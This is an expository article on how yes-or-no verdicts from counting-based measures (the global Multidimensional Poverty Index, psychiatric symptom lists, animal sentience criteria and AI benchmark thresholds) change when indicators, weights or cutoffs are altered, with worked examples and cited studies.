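# How stable are threshold verdicts from counting-based capability measures when the indicators, weights and cutoffs change?

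## How a count of indicators becomes a verdict

A counting-based measure sorts people, households or AI systems into two classes with a checklist. The assessor chooses the items, decides what satisfies each one, counts how many a case satisfies and classifies the case by whether the count reaches a cutoff. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) measures acute poverty this way, and its *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* classifies 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, as poor. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. They decide whether a model has reached one partly from a battery of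 tests, though they often add expert judgement to the count.

The output is a yes or a no, and a family's aid or a patient's treatment may depend on it. Because the verdict depends on the checklist as well as the case, two competent people could choose slightly different items or cutoffs and reach opposite verdicts on the same household. A flip is a change in the verdict when the thing measured has not changed. Noisy measurement can also cause a flip when the same case is measured twice. How easily verdicts flip, and which changes to the rule flip them, depends on how the count works.

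### The six steps

In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009), the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster turned an old practice into an explicit method. They called it the dual-cutoff method because it applies one cutoff to each item and another to the total. As an earlier example of counting, they point to *Poor Britain*, a 1985 book in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley classed people as poor if they had three or more of 26 deprivations.

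Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, classify a case in six steps. They write about poverty, but the steps also apply to AI capabilities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a hypothetical AI system, System A, has some broad ability.

1. Choose the indicators, which are the items to check. The evaluator picks six tests.
2. Set a pass mark on each indicator. The evaluator sets 50 per cent on all six tests.
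3. Mark each indicator as met (1) or not met (0). System A gets 72, 66, 58, 51, 44 and 20 per cent, which becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.
4. Give each indicator a weight, its share of the total, so that the weights sum to 1. The evaluator treats the tests as equally important, so each weighs 1/6.
5. Add up the weights of the indicators met. The sum is the score, and System A's is 4/6, or two thirds.
6. Compare the score with the overall cutoff, *k*. The evaluator has set *k* at two thirds, and a score at or above *k* earns the verdict "above". System A is above.

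The margin is the distance between a score and the overall cutoff. System A's margin is zero, so it meets the cutoff but would fall below it with one test fewer. Zero margins are common when scores can take only a few values. *Technical introduction to the AF Method*, from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), the research centre that Alkire leads, gives an example with six equally weighted indicators and a cutoff of four. Two of the four people in the example count as poor. One has all six deprivations, and the other has exactly four, which is also a margin of zero.

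In symbols, let *x*ᵢⱼ be the measurement of case *i* on indicator *j*, and *z*ⱼ the pass mark on that indicator. Then *g*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *x*ᵢⱼ falls on the side of *z*ⱼ that counts, and 0 if it does not. For a test of ability the side that counts is at or above the pass mark. For a poverty measure it is below, since poverty measures count shortfalls, and "met" there means that the person has the deprivation. Writing *w*ⱼ for the weights, the score *c*ᵢ and the verdict ρₖ are

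*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ *w*ⱼ = 1

ρₖ = 1 ("above") if *c*ᵢ ≥ *k*, and ρₖ = 0 ("below") if *c*ᵢ < *k*

where Σⱼ means "add up over all the indicators". Alkire and Foster's original paper has the weights sum to the number of indicators instead of to 1. That changes the numerals and no verdicts.

Turning measurements into ones and zeros discards information by design. System A's 72 and 51 both count as one, and its 44 and 20 both count as zero. If it improved from 72 to 100 on the first test, its overall score would not change. Alkire and Foster see two advantages to this in measuring poverty. First, many important indicators are recorded only as ordered categories, such as "fair" health or a shared latrine. Averages of such categories mean little, but it still makes sense to ask whether someone falls below a given line. Second, the coding stops a surplus in one area from cancelling a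 shortfall in another, so a long education does not make up for hunger. They concede that a small change in a measurement close to a pass mark can change a person's status.

### Any one indicator, all of them, or a number between

The overall cutoff, *k*, can be any value above 0 and up to 1. The union rule sets *k* no higher than the smallest weight, so meeting any one indicator is enough. The intersection rule sets *k* = 1, so a case must meet every indicator. Any cutoff between these gives an intermediate rule.

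Three more invented systems show the difference. They take the same six tests as System A, with the same pass mark. System B passes five, System C three and System D two.

| System | Tests passed | Score | Union rule | *k* = 2/3 | Intersection rule | Margin at *k* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.67 | above | above | below | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.83 | above | above | below | 1/6 |
| C | 3 | 0.50 | above | below | below | 1/6 |
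| D | 2 | 0.33 | above | below | below | 1/3 |

All four systems have the ability under the union rule, two have it under a two-thirds cutoff, and none has it under the intersection rule. Verdicts on real data can also vary widely. Alkire and Foster applied three equally weighted indicators to a 2000 survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults: low household spending, low body mass index and fewer than six years of schooling. The union rule classified 57.7 per cent of the adults as poor, a cutoff of two deprivations classified 22.5 per cent as poor, and the intersection rule 3.9 per cent.

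The union rule, which counts anyone with at least one deprivation as poor, and the intersection rule, which requires every deprivation, have the advantage that their results don't depend on the weights. But Alkire and colleagues warn that the results then become extremely sensitive to which indicators are on the list. With a long list, the union rule also counts most of a population as poor, including people whose single deprivation has some cause other than poverty, while the intersection rule misses someone who is healthy but deprived in everything else. Most working measures therefore use an intermediate cutoff, but no formula determines it. Alkire and Foster treat the choice of *k* as a judgement about how many deprivations are too many, or as a policy tool. For example, an agency with money for a tenth of the population can raise *k* until roughly a tenth still count as poor.

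### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and OPHI have published the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) since 2010, and economists have recomputed it under other weights and cutoffs, so it is a good measure for studying verdict flips. It has ten indicators in three groups. UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives the pass marks in full, summarized below.

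| Group | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any member under 70 with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member who is old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-age child is out of school before the age for finishing class 8 | 1/6 |
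| Standard of living | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Sanitation | its toilet is unimproved, or it shares the toilet with other households | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Drinking water | it has no improved source, or the walk there and back takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
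| Standard of living | Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 |

The weights are nested. Each group gets a third of the total, split equally among its indicators. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, justify this on the ground that health, education and living standards matter about equally for policy. A death in the family counts three times as much as a lack of electricity, only because health has two indicators and living standards have six.

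The overall cutoff is one third. A household can reach it by being deprived in two of the health and education indicators, in one of those and three living standards indicators, or in all six living standards indicators. The verdict then applies to everyone in the household. If one child is undernourished, the measure treats the whole household as deprived in nutrition. The survey data make this simplification necessary, but it hides differences between household members.

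UNDP illustrates the arithmetic with four imaginary households. In the first, a child has died and the family cooks with solid fuel, so the household scores 1/6 + 1/18, or 22.2 per cent, and is not poor. The third has an undernourished member and lacks electricity, decent sanitation, safe water and clean fuel, so it scores 1/6 + 4/18, or 38.9 per cent, and is poor. The second scores 72.2 per cent and the fourth 50.0. UNDP also classes people scoring from one fifth up to one third as "vulnerable" to poverty, which includes the first household, and people scoring one half or more as in "severe" poverty. The fourth household is exactly at the cutoff for severe poverty, with no more margin than System A.

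The four households hold 20 people, of whom 16 live in the three poor ones, so 80 per cent of people are poor. UNDP reports this share, called the incidence, and the intensity, which is the average score of poor people (here 56.3 per cent). The published MPI value is the product of the two, 0.450 in the example. Multiplying by intensity makes the index rise when a poor person acquires one more deprivation, which leaves the incidence unchanged.

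### Four results that can hold or give way

Changing a weight or a cutoff can affect four results: the verdict on one case, the set of cases above the cutoff, the share of cases above it, and the ranking of groups by that share. If no verdict changes, the set, the share and the ranking stay the same too. But the share and the ranking can also stay the same when some verdicts change.

The ranking of groups is often the most stable result. Alkire and Foster applied four equally weighted indicators (income, self-reported health, health insurance and a high school diploma) to 45,884 American adults surveyed in 2004. With a cutoff of two deprivations, 39 per cent of Hispanic adults were classed as poor, against 21 per cent of African-American and 9 per cent of white adults. With a cutoff of all four, the figures fall to about 1.4, 0.6 and 0.1 per cent. The order of the three groups does not change.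 A government that wanted to know which group was worst off could therefore have used either cutoff, but nearly everyone it classed as poor under the lower cutoff would not have been classed as poor under the higher one.

Even when the verdict on each person stays the same, the ranking of countries can depend on which measure is used. In their 2025 note on the global index, Alkire and colleagues compare Tanzania, where 47.2 per cent of people are poor, with Senegal, where 45.1 per cent are. Tanzania is poorer by this share. But poor people in Senegal have a higher average deprivation score (50.2 per cent, against 46.9 in Tanzania), and the MPI value, which reflects both the share and the score, is higher for Senegal, at 0.226 against 0.221.

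The share is the figure newspapers report, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with how people live. The 2026 update put the number of poor people 51.5 million higher than the previous update, the first increase since the index began. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase to revised population estimates in countries without new surveys. It attributes the rest to a mixture of changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and changes to the checklist itself, because successive surveys covered different indicators.

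None of these aggregates helps much with a single case. A household wants to know about its own verdict. Anyone deciding what to do about one AI model likewise wants to know about that model's verdict, and has no population to average over.

### Same share, different people

The poverty rate can also stay the same while the set of people counted as poor changes. Take ten people and three indicators: poor health, no schooling and bad housing. Persons 1 and 2 are in poor health, persons 3 and 4 are in poor health and have no schooling, persons 5 and 6 have no schooling, and the other four have no deprivations. A person counts as poor if the weights of their deprivations add up to at least one half. One analyst gives health a weight of 1/2 and the other two indicators 1/4 each, and finds persons 1 to 4 poor. A second analyst gives schooling 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, and finds persons 3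 to 6 poor. Both report a poverty rate of 40 per cent, but they classify four of the ten people differently.

The Jaccard overlap picks this up. Of all the cases that at least one of two rules classes as above, it is the share that both do:

*J* = (cases above under both rules) / (cases above under at least one)

Both analysts class persons 3 and 4 as poor, and each of persons 1 to 6 is classed as poor by at least one analyst, so *J* is 2/6, or 33 per cent. An overlap of 100 per cent means that the sets are identical, and 0 means that they have no members in common. *J* falls faster than one might expect, because replacing a shared member of one set with someone from neither set lowers the numerator by one and raises the denominator by one. If two sets of equal size have nine tenths of their members in common, *J* is about 82 per cent. Two rules that each class 18.9 per cent of people as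 poor could in principle select entirely different people.

Income measures and counts of deprivations often disagree in this way. Evans, Nogales and Robson (2020) compared the two in *Monetary and Multidimensional Poverty* and found that the mismatches are important, particularly in poorer countries.

Some changes to a rule cannot produce swaps. If only the overall cutoff rises, people can leave the set above it but nobody can join. The smaller set then lies inside the larger one, so *J* can be calculated from the two shares alone, by dividing the smaller by the larger. For the Indonesian adults, raising the cutoff from one deprivation to two gives 22.5/57.7, or 39 per cent, and raising it from two to three gives 17 per cent. New weights can move some people out of the set and others in, as happened with persons 1, 2, 5 and 6, and so can replacing one indicator with another. After either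 of these changes, counting the flipped verdicts requires comparing them case by case.

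## Changing the list: adding, dropping and duplicating indicators

The hypothetical System A passed four of six tests, exactly meeting the two-thirds cutoff. Suppose a second evaluator keeps the pass marks and the cutoff but adds or removes one test. The verdict then depends on whether System A passed that test and whether the cutoff is a share of the list or a fixed number of tests.

| Change to the list | Tests passed | Share | Cutoff of two thirds | Cutoff of four tests |
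|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | above | above |
| Drop a test it passed | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | below | below |
| Drop a test it failed | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | above | above |
| Add a test it passes | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | above | above |
| Add a test it fails | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | below | above |

With six tests, a cutoff of two thirds is the same as a cutoff of four. If a seventh test is added, two thirds means at least five, so the evaluator has to decide whether the cutoff was meant as a fraction or a fixed number.

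A little algebra gives the effect of any such change. If a system meets *m* of *n* equally weighted indicators and the cutoff is a share *k*, its surplus is

*s* = *m* − *kn*

and the verdict is "above" whenever *s* is zero or more. Adding an indicator that the system does not meet lowers *s* by *k*. Dropping one that it meets lowers *s* by 1 − *k*. With a cutoff of two thirds, an added failure therefore costs twice as much as a dropped pass. System B, which passed five of six tests, has a surplus of 1. It stays above the cutoff after one added failure but not after two (5 of 8), and it could lose three of its passes and still have 2 of 3.

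When the cutoff is a fixed number of passes, adding tests can help a system reach it but can't make a system fall below it. System C passed three of six tests. If it passes a seventh, it reaches a cutoff of four, although its share of passes is only 0.57. Under the two-thirds rule, it would need three more passes, for 6 of 9.

The cutoff for major depression is a count, five of nine symptoms, while the cutoff for the global MPI is a share, one third of the total weight. A share also needs a rule for missing data, and that rule can change the verdict. *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues, 2022) analysed surveys from 105 countries, of which 17 lacked one of the ten indicators and one lacked two. The missing indicator was usually nutrition or child mortality. The MPI gives a missing indicator's weight to the others in its group. The health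 group contains only those two, so when a survey has no data on nutrition, child mortality carries the group's full weight of one third. That equals the overall cutoff, so a single recent child death makes a household poor even if it has no other deprivation. In a country with complete data, the same household would score one sixth and would not be counted as poor.

### Two lists for one illness

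Psychiatry has competing symptom lists for major depression. The long list has nine symptoms, including four bodily ones: changes in appetite, changes in sleep, slowed or agitated movement, and fatigue. These four are also common in people with physical illnesses, and one shortened definition leaves them out and requires three of the other five (low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death). A patient with low mood, loss of interest, insomnia, poor appetite and fatigue has depression by the long list, with five of nine symptoms, but not by the short one, with two of five. A patient with low mood, loss of interest and a sense of worthlessness has depression by the short list, with three of five, but not by the long one, with three of nine.

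The two main definitions of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) differ more. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, has 20 symptoms in four groups and requires at least one symptom of intrusion, one of avoidance, two of negative thoughts and mood, and two of arousal. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, has a much shorter list and requires one symptom from each of three groups: re-experiencing the event, avoiding reminders of it, and a persistent sense of threat.

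Suppose two trauma survivors both have nightmares and avoid reminders of the trauma. The first is also easily startled but has no other symptoms. This person meets the ICD-11 definition of PTSD but not the DSM-5 one, which also requires negative thoughts and moods. The second has bleak beliefs about the world, feels detached from others, is irritable and cannot concentrate. This person meets the DSM-5 definition but is neither watchful nor easily startled, and so lacks the sense of threat that ICD-11 requires. Each definition includes people the other excludes, so a clinic that switched from one to the other would gain some patients and lose others.

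### The 2018 revision of the poverty index

An indicator's definition can change while its name stays the same. The 2018 revision of the MPI redefined five of its ten indicators without adding or dropping any, and kept the same weights and overall cutoff. Child mortality had counted a child's death at any time in the past, and now counted only deaths in the five years before the survey. Nutrition began to count stunted children (too short for their age) as well as underweight ones. The schooling requirement rose from five years to six, the housing indicator began to cover walls and roofs as well as floors, and the asset list gained a computer and an animal cart.

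Alkire and colleagues applied the old and new definitions to the same survey data, covering 8.78 million people, so every difference came from the definitions. Under the new definitions, the proportion of people counted as deprived was about 10 percentage points lower for child mortality, but about 4 points higher for nutrition, 3 for schooling and 8 for housing. These changes largely cancelled out, and the proportion of people in the developing world classed as poor was 24.1 per cent under the old definitions and 23.2 per cent under the new ones.

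The changes need not cancel out for a given household. For example, two households that lack electricity, decent sanitation and safe water would each score 3/18. If one lost a child eight years before the survey, the old version adds 1/6, which brings its score to one third and classes it as poor; the new version does not. If the other has a child who is stunted but not underweight, it becomes poor under the new version only.

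The published shares limit how much the two sets of poor people can overlap. In East Asia and the Pacific, the share of poor people fell from 7.63 per cent under the old version to 5.85 per cent under the new one. At least 23 per cent of the people classed as poor under the old version were therefore not poor under the new one, so the Jaccard overlap cannot exceed 77 per cent. For the developing world as a whole, the maximum is 96.5 per cent. The true overlaps are lower if anyone became poor under the new definitions, as the second household did.

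The ranking of countries hardly changed. Alkire and colleagues compared every pair of countries by MPI value and tested whether each difference was statistically significant. The result was the same under both versions for 93 per cent of the 5,356 pairs. Among the pairs with a significant difference under the new version, 99 per cent had the same order under the old one.

### Eight criteria for sentience

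Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, advised the British government on whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They used eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system:

1. receptors for harmful stimuli (nociceptors)
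2. brain regions that combine information from different senses
3. connections between the receptors and those regions
4. responses to harm that painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents alter

The other four concern behaviour:

5. weighing a threat against a reward
6. protecting an injury in a flexible way
7. learning by association, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it
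8. seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured

For each criterion, the authors rated their confidence that a group of animals satisfied it, from none to very high. A criterion counted towards the grade if their confidence was high or very high. They graded the evidence of sentience "very strong" if seven or eight criteria counted, "strong" for five or six, "substantial" for three or four, and "some" for two. With one or none, they classed sentience as unknown or unlikely. The table applies this rule to their ratings and shows what the grade would be with one criterion fewer or more.

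| Group | Criteria met | Grade | With one fewer | With one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | very strong | strong | very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | strong | substantial | strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | substantial | substantial | strong |
| Squid | 4 | substantial | substantial | strong |
| Anomuran crabs (such as hermit crabs) | 3 | substantial | some | substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 | substantial | some | substantial |
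| Spiny lobsters | 2 | some | unknown | substantial |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | some | unknown | substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | unknown | unknown | some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | unknown | unknown | some |

Every grade in the table would change if the animal's count moved by one criterion in at least one direction. No grade covers more than two counts, so only an animal with a count of zero or eight could be sure of keeping its grade after gaining or losing a criterion. The report's foreword places caridean shrimps under substantial evidence, which requires three criteria, but its ratings give them only two.

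All ten groups met the first criterion, nociceptors, so it doesn't distinguish between them, and Birch and colleagues warn that a non-sentient animal could easily meet it too. But it adds one to every count, which has the same effect as lowering every cutoff by one. Dropping it would lower six of the ten grades, including those of octopuses and true crabs, whether the cutoffs stayed as counts or were rescaled to the same proportions of the seven remaining criteria.

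Birch and colleagues never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. Where a criterion went unmet, the evidence was thin, so a low count does not mean that the animals failed. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs far more than nautiluses or penaeid shrimps, so the count partly measures how much research each group has received. New studies can therefore change a group's grade even if the animals themselves have not changed.

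Some of the grades have changed since 2021. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a later review of the crabs and lobsters, has the same counts as before, with five criteria for true crabs and three each for anomuran crabs and for astacid lobsters and crayfish. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), an update for the octopus and its relatives, has octopuses down from seven criteria to six, cuttlefish up from four to six and squid up from four to five. By the 2021 bands, the evidence is now strong for all three, down from very strong for octopuses, although the update calls the evidence for squid "substantial". The wording of the criteria has also changed. In a draft of the update, Schnell, Browning and colleagues no longer accept the simplest kind of conditioning as evidence of learning.

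Birch and colleagues did not base their policy advice on such fine distinctions. They call the grading scheme a rule of thumb, and they recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses, which met only one criterion. They also decided against numerical weights because they thought these would be somewhat arbitrary. But a plain count weights all eight criteria equally, even though Birch and colleagues consider the eighth compelling in its own right and the first only a small part of a case.

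### Duplicates are hidden weight

When two indicators measure nearly the same thing, it counts twice in the score. Schnell and colleagues considered this when choosing their criteria. An earlier list for animal pain had separate items for animals that give themselves painkillers and animals that accept a disadvantage to get them, but they treat these as two ways of meeting one criterion. Some overlap may remain. In her foreword to the 2021 report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asks whether the fourth and eighth criteria tend to be met together, since both involve painkillers.

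Adding near-copies of a test can change a verdict. If the evaluator adds a near-copy of a test that System A failed, System A's score falls to 4 of 7 and the verdict flips, although the evaluator has learned almost nothing new about the system. Someone who wanted System C to pass the cutoff could add three near-copies of a test it passes, raising its score from 3 of 6 to 6 of 9. If the cutoff were fixed at four tests, one near-copy would be enough.

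One remedy is to make similar tests share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, work out how to do this for AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Each task becomes a point in space, and similar tasks lie close together. Every location within a distance *r* of at least one task has one vote, which it splits equally among all the tasks within that distance. A task's weight is its share of the total vote:

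*w*(*x*) = (1/*V*) ∫ 1/*N*(*z*) d*z*

The integral runs over all locations *z* within *r* of task *x*, *N*(*z*) is the number of tasks within *r* of *z*, and *V* is the total volume within *r* of at least one task.

In an example with *r* = 1, three tasks lie on a line, two of them half a unit apart and the third far away. Each task covers a stretch of length 2, but the stretches of the close pair overlap by 1.5 units, so the three together cover 4.5 units. Each close task gets the 0.5 units that only it covers plus half of the overlap, for a weight of 1.25/4.5, or 0.28. The distant task gets 2/4.5, or 0.44. If the close pair were identical, the weights would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the pair would together count as one task.

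Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that every task gets some weight, near-copies get nearly equal weights, a small change in a task has a small effect, and a new near-copy barely affects tasks that are far from it. They also show that it is too strong to require, however natural it seems, that a cluster of near-copies always keep the same total weight. Combined with equal weights for tasks in symmetrical positions, this requirement would give some near-identical tasks very different weights. In their example, one task gets 1/4 and two others, almost indistinguishable from it, get 1/8 each.

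Even with these weights, adding a near-copy of a test can shift the weights enough to flip a verdict when the score is exactly at the cutoff. If the seventh test is an exact copy of one that System A failed, the two copies split a weight of 1/6, and the score stays at two thirds. But if the copy is 0.1 units away from the original, and the other tests are all far apart, the seven tests cover 12.1 units, and the four that System A passed cover 8 of them. The score is then 0.661, just below the cutoff.

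With this method, the evaluator must also make the hardest judgements, which are how similar any two tasks are and how large *r* should be. The MPI has a cruder version of the same protection. Each of its three groups has a fixed third of the weight, so adding a seventh living standards indicator would reduce the weights of the other six but not those of the health and education indicators.

### Near-ties between AI models

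Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how changing the questions affects the ranking of language models with almost equal scores. They used thousands of models' answers to every question in five benchmarks. Some questions favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another family of equal overall ability. Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions that did this least, and weighted them so that each subject and difficulty level counted for as much as before. They used some developers' models to choose the questions, then scored other developers' models on them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves of the questions, matched in the same way.

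The overall rankings changed little. Their rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs within one percentage point of each other were much less stable.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed on a random half (median) | Order reversed on the least family-dependent half |
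|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 18.5% | 47.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 25.2% | 42.1% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 16.3% | 40.7% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 11.4% | 30.9% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 34.7% | 33.8% |

If the original order carried no information, about half the pairs would reverse. A lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro therefore predicted almost nothing about which model would lead on the less family-dependent questions. WinoGrande was the exception, with no more reversals than a random half of the questions produced. Zheng and Yang found no model family that gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the reversals do not come from removing a bias towards one developer's models.

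These results are for rankings, and verdicts against a fixed cutoff differ in two ways. They should flip somewhat less often, because only the model's own score moves, whereas in a ranking its rival's score moves too. But if the new questions are harder, every model's score falls, which can push many models below the cutoff without changing their ranking. Zheng and Yang matched their halves for difficulty, which an evaluator who replaces an old test with a new one often cannot do.

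### Diverse lists and stable results

A benchmark with very different tasks covers more of what people care about, but the best model also varies more from task to task. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zhang and Hardt (2024) described a trade-off between diversity and stability in such benchmarks. Their analysis draws on Arrow's theorem, a result about voting which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the combined order of two options should not depend on how a third is ranked.

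Gordienko and colleagues show real rankings that violate this condition. They ranked 15 language models on world history questions by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, the least accurate model, GPT-3.5 moved above Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

Arrow's theorem allows for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Sometimes the models can be lined up, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point in the line and falls with distance on either side. A majority vote among the measures then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model cannot reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426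 of them the rankings had this structure in all 57 subjects. An evaluator therefore has to check for it in each new set of models and measures.

A count with fixed pass marks avoids this problem, because System A's score depends only on its own results. The problem returns if a pass mark is relative, such as "among the best quarter of models tested". Even with fixed pass marks, verdicts are less stable when the tests are diverse. If all six tests always agreed, every system would pass all or none, and no change to the list could flip a verdict. The more the tests disagree, the more systems get middling scores, where one test can decide the verdict.

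Counts also limit the damage from a bad indicator. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks, then corrupted some of the tasks so that they ranked the systems in reverse. When they averaged raw scores, two to five corrupted tasks were enough to make the final ranking badly wrong. When they combined ranks instead, it took five to ten if they pooled the rankings from all tasks in one step, and ten or eleven if they first made one ranking per task. Ranks are more robust because they are bounded, so an extreme score can't dominate the result as it can in an average. Pass marks have a similar effect, since failing a test can lower a system's total by no more than that test's weight.

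### Does a longer list help?

When one indicator can flip a verdict, using more indicators can make the verdict more stable, at least in principle. The frailty index is an example. Geriatricians compute it as the share of health problems a person has from a long list, often of 30 or more, and many treat a score of 25 per cent or more as frail. Suppose a woman has 24 of the 80 problems a clinic could check, or 30 per cent, and the clinic picks its list from the 80 at random. With 20 items, she would fall below the cutoff on one list in five. With 40 items it would be one in nine, and with 60 about one in forty.

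In *Position*, a paper on "state of the art" claims about AI models, Oh (2026) argues that longer task lists do not solve the problem for benchmarks. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and called a lead fragile if it failed any of three checks. The leader had to win on more than 60 per cent of tasks, its average lead had to exceed a fifth of the task-to-task variation in that lead, and it had to stay ahead when any fifth of the tasks was removed. Between 39 and 75 per cent of leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. The highest figure came from a forecasting benchmark with 72 datasets, the most of any leaderboard. On MMLU, the rate stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 of the subjects or all 57. Oh attributes this to tasks in one benchmark sharing sources and design, so that an extra task adds little independent evidence.

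That explanation may be right, but the MMLU result is weak support for it. All three checks are proportions or ratios, and there is no reason to expect these to improve as a list grows. A model that wins 55 per cent of tasks will win about that share whether the list has 7 tasks or 57. The longer list gives a more precise estimate of the share but doesn't widen the lead. Oh has therefore shown that many leads are narrow, which matters, but not that chance affects long lists as much as short ones.

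When Zheng and Yang halved benchmarks at random, WinoGrande, their shortest with 1,267 questions, had the most reversals, at 34.7 per cent. MMLU, the longest with 14,042, had 16.3 per cent. Longer benchmarks do seem less sensitive to random selection. But when Zheng and Yang selected half of MMLU's questions according to a principle, 40.7 per cent of near-ties reversed, even though about 7,000 questions remained. Evaluators who disagree about which questions belong on the list therefore cannot settle the matter by using thousands of them.

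## Changing the weights: which combinations reach the cutoff

Evaluators who agree on a list of indicators may still disagree about the weights, but often the disagreement does not change the verdict. Suppose three indicators have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the overall cutoff is 0.5. No single indicator reaches the cutoff, but any two do, since even the smallest weight brings either of the others to 0.51. Equal weights of one third would give the same rule, so the indicator weighted 0.02 affects the verdict as much as either of the others.

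Weighted voting works the same way, and Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016) set out the mathematics in *Characterization of threshold functions*. The voters correspond to indicators, and a group of voters wins if its votes reach a quota. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen members, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. Giving each permanent member 7 votes and each other member 1, with a quota of 39, has this effect. The five permanent members and any four others have 39 votes, but if one permanent member is missing, the other fourteen members have only 38. The same groups win if each permanent member has 100 votes and the quota is 504.

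Weights therefore affect a verdict only by determining which combinations of indicators reach the cutoff. New weights change the verdict on a case only if they move the total weight of the indicators it meets across the cutoff. With three indicators and a cutoff of one half, any two indicators suffice if every weight is below a half. If one weight is above a half, that indicator alone decides the verdict. If an evaluator picked the weights uniformly at random, any two indicators would suffice a quarter of the time, and a single indicator would decide the verdict the rest of the time.

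A weight of exactly one half is a special case because the indicator with that weight reaches the cutoff alone, and so do the other two together. The two analysts who classified ten people by health, schooling and housing disagreed about four of them. One had given a weight of one half to health and the other to schooling. If each had used 0.49 instead and split the rest equally, neither poor health alone nor a lack of schooling alone would have reached the cutoff, and the analysts would have agreed about all ten people.

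### Rules that weights cannot express

Instead of setting weights, an evaluator could list the combinations of indicators that earn the verdict "above". The only sensible restriction is that meeting more indicators should never change a verdict from "above" to "below". With three indicators, 20 rules satisfy this restriction. Two are trivial because they give every case the same verdict. The table gives the other 18, with weights that produce each kind.

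| Rule | Number of versions | Example weights | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular indicator | 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Either of two particular indicators | 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both of two particular indicators | 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One particular indicator, or both of the others | 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One particular indicator and at least one other | 3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
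| Any one | 1 | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/3 each | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 each | 1 |

If the cutoff can be zero or more than 1, weights can also produce the trivial rules, and therefore all 20. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the same count and lists the rules under *Dedekind numbers or Dedekind's problem*.

With four indicators, weights are no longer enough. There are 168 rules under which meeting more never hurts, a figure that both OEIS and *On Dedekind's problem for complete simple games* (2010) give. Weights can express 150 of them, according to another OEIS entry, *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. (The entry counts classes of rules, and each class contains exactly one under which meeting more never hurts.)

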